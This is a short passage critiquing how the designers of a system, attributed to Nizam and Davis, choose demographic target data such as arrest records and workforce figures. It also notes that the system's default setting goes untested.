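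The system's designers also make choices. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis reject arrest records as a target because the records reflect policing patterns. That is sensible, but the system accepts workforce figures, which reflect hiring patterns. Nizam and Davis did not test how users would set targets in practice. If a user never opened the menu, the provider's default would still determine who appears.
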